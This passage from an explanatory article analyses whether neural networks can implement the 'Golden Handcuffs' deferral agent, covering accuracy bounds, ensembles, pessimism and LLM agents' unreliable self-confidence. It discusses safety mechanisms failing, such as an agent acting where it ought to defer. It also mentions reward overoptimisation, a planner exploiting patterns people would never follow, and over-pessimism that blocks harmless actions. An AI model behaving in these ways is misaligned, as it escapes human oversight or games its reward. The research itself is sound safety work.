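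A network with limited memory may also lose information about earlier observations. Suwandi shows that the lost information sets a minimum for the training error. In the simplest case, the first observation is a coin toss and the second repeats it. If the network doesn't retain the first, its average error in predicting the second can't fall below one bit, however long it trains. In the laboratory, a network whose memory covers only the past month can't determine whether both airlock doors have ever been open before.

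No single computable predictor can keep its error bounded over ever longer episodes either. For any such predictor, one can build a sequence that continues at each step with the symbol to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, or nearly so. The sequence is computable, so it has some weight $w$ in the prior, and after $H$ steps the divergence is at least $0.68\,wH - 1$ bits. This matters little in practice because the program that produces the sequence has to contain the predictor, so $w$ would be extremely small for a large network.

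### The accuracy that the safety trigger needs

The Golden Handcuffs agent defers when its best expected value is −1 or less. Because its rewards range from $-L$ to 1, an error of $b$ on the scale from 0 to 1 becomes an error of $(L+1)b$. Suwandi proves that an agent using the network defers exactly when the ideal agent would if

$$|V^*_\xi - (-1)| \ >\ (L+1)b + \zeta$$

where $b$ has to cover every policy that the planner considers, and $\zeta$ is the planner's own error.

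The highest possible value is 1, so the left-hand side can be at most 2 when the agent ought to act. With $L = 2^{20}$ and a perfect planner, $b$ therefore has to be below $2/(2^{20}+1)$, or about $2\times10^{-6}$. Even if the coverage is perfect, so that $c = 1$ and $\delta_\pi(c) = 0$, the formula for value error then requires

$$\eta < \frac{2}{\ln 2}\big(1.9\times10^{-6}\big)^2 \approx 10^{-11}\ \text{bits}$$

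per episode. At that level, it would take about 100 billion episodes to collect a single bit of evidence, on average, that the network differs from the ideal mixture. With $L = 99$, an error of 0.001 bits would be enough. But each extra bit in the description of a catastrophe doubles the required $L$, which divides the permitted training error by four. At $L = 2^{40}$ the limit is about $10^{-23}$ bits.

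The formula is stricter than it needs to be for rare disasters. Suppose the ideal mixture predicts a reward of 1 forever, except for a three in a million chance of $-L$ forever. Its value is about −2.1, so the agent defers. An agent using a network that puts the chance at one in a million calculates a value of about −0.05, so it acts. This mistake adds $1.9\times10^{-6}$ bits to the training error if the situation arises in every episode, so an accuracy of around a millionth of a bit might be enough in a case like this. That is still a very small difference to detect in training, and if the situation arises in only one episode in 10,000, the mistake adds $2\times10^{-10}$ bits.

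Suwandi also suggests a conservative rule of deferring whenever the network's value is at most $-1 + (L+1)b$. An agent with this rule never misses a deferral that the ideal agent would make. However, if $(L+1)b$ is 2 or more, the agent always defers, because no value exceeds 1. Guaranteeing that it acts when the ideal value is 1 requires $b$ to be half as large as before, which lowers the permitted training error to about $3\times10^{-12}$ bits. Designers who don't know $b$ could raise the threshold by guesswork, but would lose the guarantee.

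These figures don't prove that raising $L$ makes a real agent less safe. As Suwandi points out, a larger $L$ also changes the values themselves and the policies the planner chooses.

### The same deferrals with different actions

Even if the network defers at the right times, it may act differently from the ideal agent when it doesn't defer. In Suwandi's example, two actions are tied, and a tiny prediction error makes the learned planner fail in a world where the ideal planner succeeds. The learned planner fails there every time, even as the training error shrinks to zero and although the training data cover both actions well. Exact ties are a special case, but near-ties are common. The ideal planner's success here also depended on luck in breaking the tie.

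The Golden Handcuffs theorem gives the ideal agent a second protection by limiting how novel its chosen action can be. A learned agent might keep some of this protection if it applied the conservative rule to the chosen action as well as to the present history. If the network's value for the action is above $-1 + (L+1)b$ and its error is at most $(L+1)b$, the ideal value is above $-1$, and the theorem's limit on novelty follows. But this requires $b$ to be a valid error bound for what happens after that action, and Suwandi's results provide no such bound for an action that nobody took in training.

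### A few networks in place of the plausible set

Designers can also train several networks on the same data and use the lowest of their predictions. Such an *ensemble* resembles a small plausible set, but the safety proof also requires that when an action is about to cause $E$, at least one model in the set assigns that action a value of 0.

Suppose five networks are trained on a log in which the two airlock doors were never open at the same time. They predict values between 0.78 and 0.84 for opening both doors, and 0.75 for keeping one shut. The pessimistic agent uses the lowest prediction for each action, so it opens both doors. None of the networks predicts a disaster, because nothing in the log trained them to.

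With $\beta = 0.99$, the 2020 agent would include any doomsday model with a posterior above 1 per cent, but an ensemble might at best consist of random draws from the posterior. If a doomsday model has a posterior of 1 per cent, five draws include it with a probability of only 4.9 per cent, and it takes 299 draws to raise this to 95 per cent. For a catastrophe whose check adds 20 bits to a true model with a posterior of 1/2, it takes about six million draws. (If several models predict the same disaster, fewer draws are enough, because any one of them will do.)

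Designers could add doomsday models by hand, for example a copy of one network altered to predict a reward of 0 whenever both doors are open. This would protect only against the events the designers chose to include, so it would lose the main advantage of the 2020 theorem.

Another option is to train a network to fit the data while predicting rewards as low as possible everywhere else. It could then act as a doomsday model for many events at once. But every new history differs from the data in some way, so it is hard to decide what counts as "everywhere else". The network still predicts high rewards in unfamiliar situations if the penalty for optimism is too weak, while too strong a penalty makes the agent refuse even harmless changes, such as a new brand of test tube. Ebtekar and Cohen cite Xu and colleagues (2025) for a method of training pessimism into neural networks in a different context.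 They see this as encouraging for an implementation of Golden Handcuffs, but they have not built one.

Ensembles can be useful without meeting the conditions of the safety theorem. Thomas Coste and colleagues studied them in 2023 as a remedy for *overoptimisation*, in which training a policy against an imperfect reward model raises the predicted reward while the real quality of its output falls. Their method maximises the lowest score from several reward models, and they found that ensembles help mitigate the problem. This is evidence that a minimum over several networks can catch mistakes on which they disagree. But if all the networks make the same mistake, the minimum is as wrong as any single prediction, and shared mistakes are likely in cases that the common training data don't cover.

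### What a pessimist gains from a mentor's data

Pessimism has an advantage when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Suwandi's bounds for an ordinary planner require the data to cover two policies well, the one the planner chooses and the one it is compared with. Masatoshi Uehara and Wen Sun (2022) analysed a pessimistic planner that needs the data to cover only the comparison policy.

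The reason is easiest to see when the mentor supplied the data. Let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest value across the set of models, $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises it, and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. Then

$$V_\mu^{\hat\pi} \ \ge\ V_{\min}^{\hat\pi} \ \ge\ V_{\min}^{\pi^m} \ \approx\ V_\mu^{\pi^m}$$

The first inequality holds if the true model $\mu$ is in the set, because the minimum can't then exceed the true value. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest minimum of all policies. The last step needs data with good coverage of the mentor's policy, so that every model in the set predicts that policy's results well. The mentor's own records provide this if there are enough of them.

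In the 20-button example, a pessimist whose set includes both the mistaken network and the true model would value the all-left sequence at 1/4 and choose a different sequence. An ordinary planner that relies on the mistaken network chooses the all-left sequence every time.

The argument depends on the first inequality, which requires a set that contains the truth or something equally pessimistic about the chosen policy. Suwandi describes this as a requirement for a valid confidence set, which the training-error assumption doesn't supply, and considers a pessimistic algorithm for universal prediction future work. A designer who trains five networks in the same way can't assume that one of them is close to the truth about an untried action.

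### Using a network's own confidence

An alternative that needs less computation is to let the agent defer whenever it reports low confidence. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested how well such reports predict success. They followed agents based on four language models through tasks of up to 50 steps and compared the agents' stated confidence with a baseline that used only the current step number. The stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the baseline. Averaging over all stages of a task also hid overconfidence that appeared only late.

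Lin and colleagues also point out that accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence about the whole task. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the agent completes the task without error about 61 per cent of the time. If instead one task in 100 goes wrong at every step and the rest go perfectly, the success rate is 99 per cent, although 99 per cent of steps are right in both cases.

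The experiments covered ordinary tasks, not unprecedented events or catastrophes, and tested the agents' stated confidence rather than the expected value that triggers deferral in the Golden Handcuffs agent. Still, they give little reason to rely on self-reported confidence in the late and unusual situations where deferring matters most.

### Neural networks as approximate Solomonoff induction

Some researchers hope that large networks already come close to the ideal. Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) argue that deep networks have a built-in Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Nathan Young and Michael Witbrock (2025) explore the hypothesis that transformers, the networks behind most language models, approximate Solomonoff induction. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that if this explains the success of deep learning, existing techniques might be enough to implement their agent.

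The resemblance has a theoretical basis. Li and Teng describe an earlier result that a predictor trained on sequences from many worlds minimises its average loss by imitating the Bayesian mixture of those worlds. If the worlds come from a universal prior, the best predictor is Solomonoff induction. But real training data don't come from such a prior, and as Suwandi points out, the hypothesis about transformers doesn't establish that any particular network has a small training error.

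If the hypothesis is right, it mainly helps with performance. A network that prefers simple explanations should learn regularities quickly and extend them sensibly to familiar kinds of situations. This supports the assumption that a learned agent could come to predict the results of its mentor's actions.

Safety depends on explanations with low posterior probability. Suppose the models that predict disaster from some event have a combined posterior of one in a million, and the mentor then causes the event without any harm. The ideal mixture gave this harmless outcome a probability of 0.999999. A network that gave disaster no probability at all would have given the harmless outcome a probability of 1, so its loss would be lower by 1.4 millionths of a bit. Training on real records therefore slightly favours this network, even though the small probability of disaster that it leaves out would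 have kept the agent safe. If the event never happens in the records, the network and the ideal mixture have exactly the same loss.

The preference for simplicity may even work against safety. The doomsday model is the true model with an extra clause, so a network that learns only the simplest explanation will omit that clause. The ideal mixture also gives the simpler model more weight, but it keeps the doomsday model at a small weight, which can be enough to make the agent cautious when $L$ is large.

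Designers could try to restore the missing doubt by training the agent in simulated worlds where a randomly chosen short program determines when disaster begins. But if disasters were only as frequent as the ideal prior implies, a one-in-a-million disaster would appear only about 1,000 times in a billion episodes. Designers could include such disasters more often, which would amount to choosing a more pessimistic prior.

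Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter (2025) showed that a universal predictor of actions and observations together may lose the guarantees that hold for one that predicts only the environment's responses. A language model trained on complete transcripts predicts both sides of a conversation, so it is not necessarily a good world-model for choosing actions, even if it predicts the conversation well. A planner that uses the model may also find and exploit simple patterns that people would never follow, as the teacher that learned to say nothing did.

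Suwandi proposes testing these concerns directly in a finite set of small artificial worlds with known probabilities, where a computer can calculate the ideal values and the coverage exactly. Researchers could include a doomsday model with a known weight, train a network on episodes from these worlds, and check whether its predicted value falls as far as it should when the doomsday event is one action away. If it doesn't, that would show that ordinary training loses the doomsday model even when the right answer is known. Passing the test wouldn't establish that the network approximates a universal prior.
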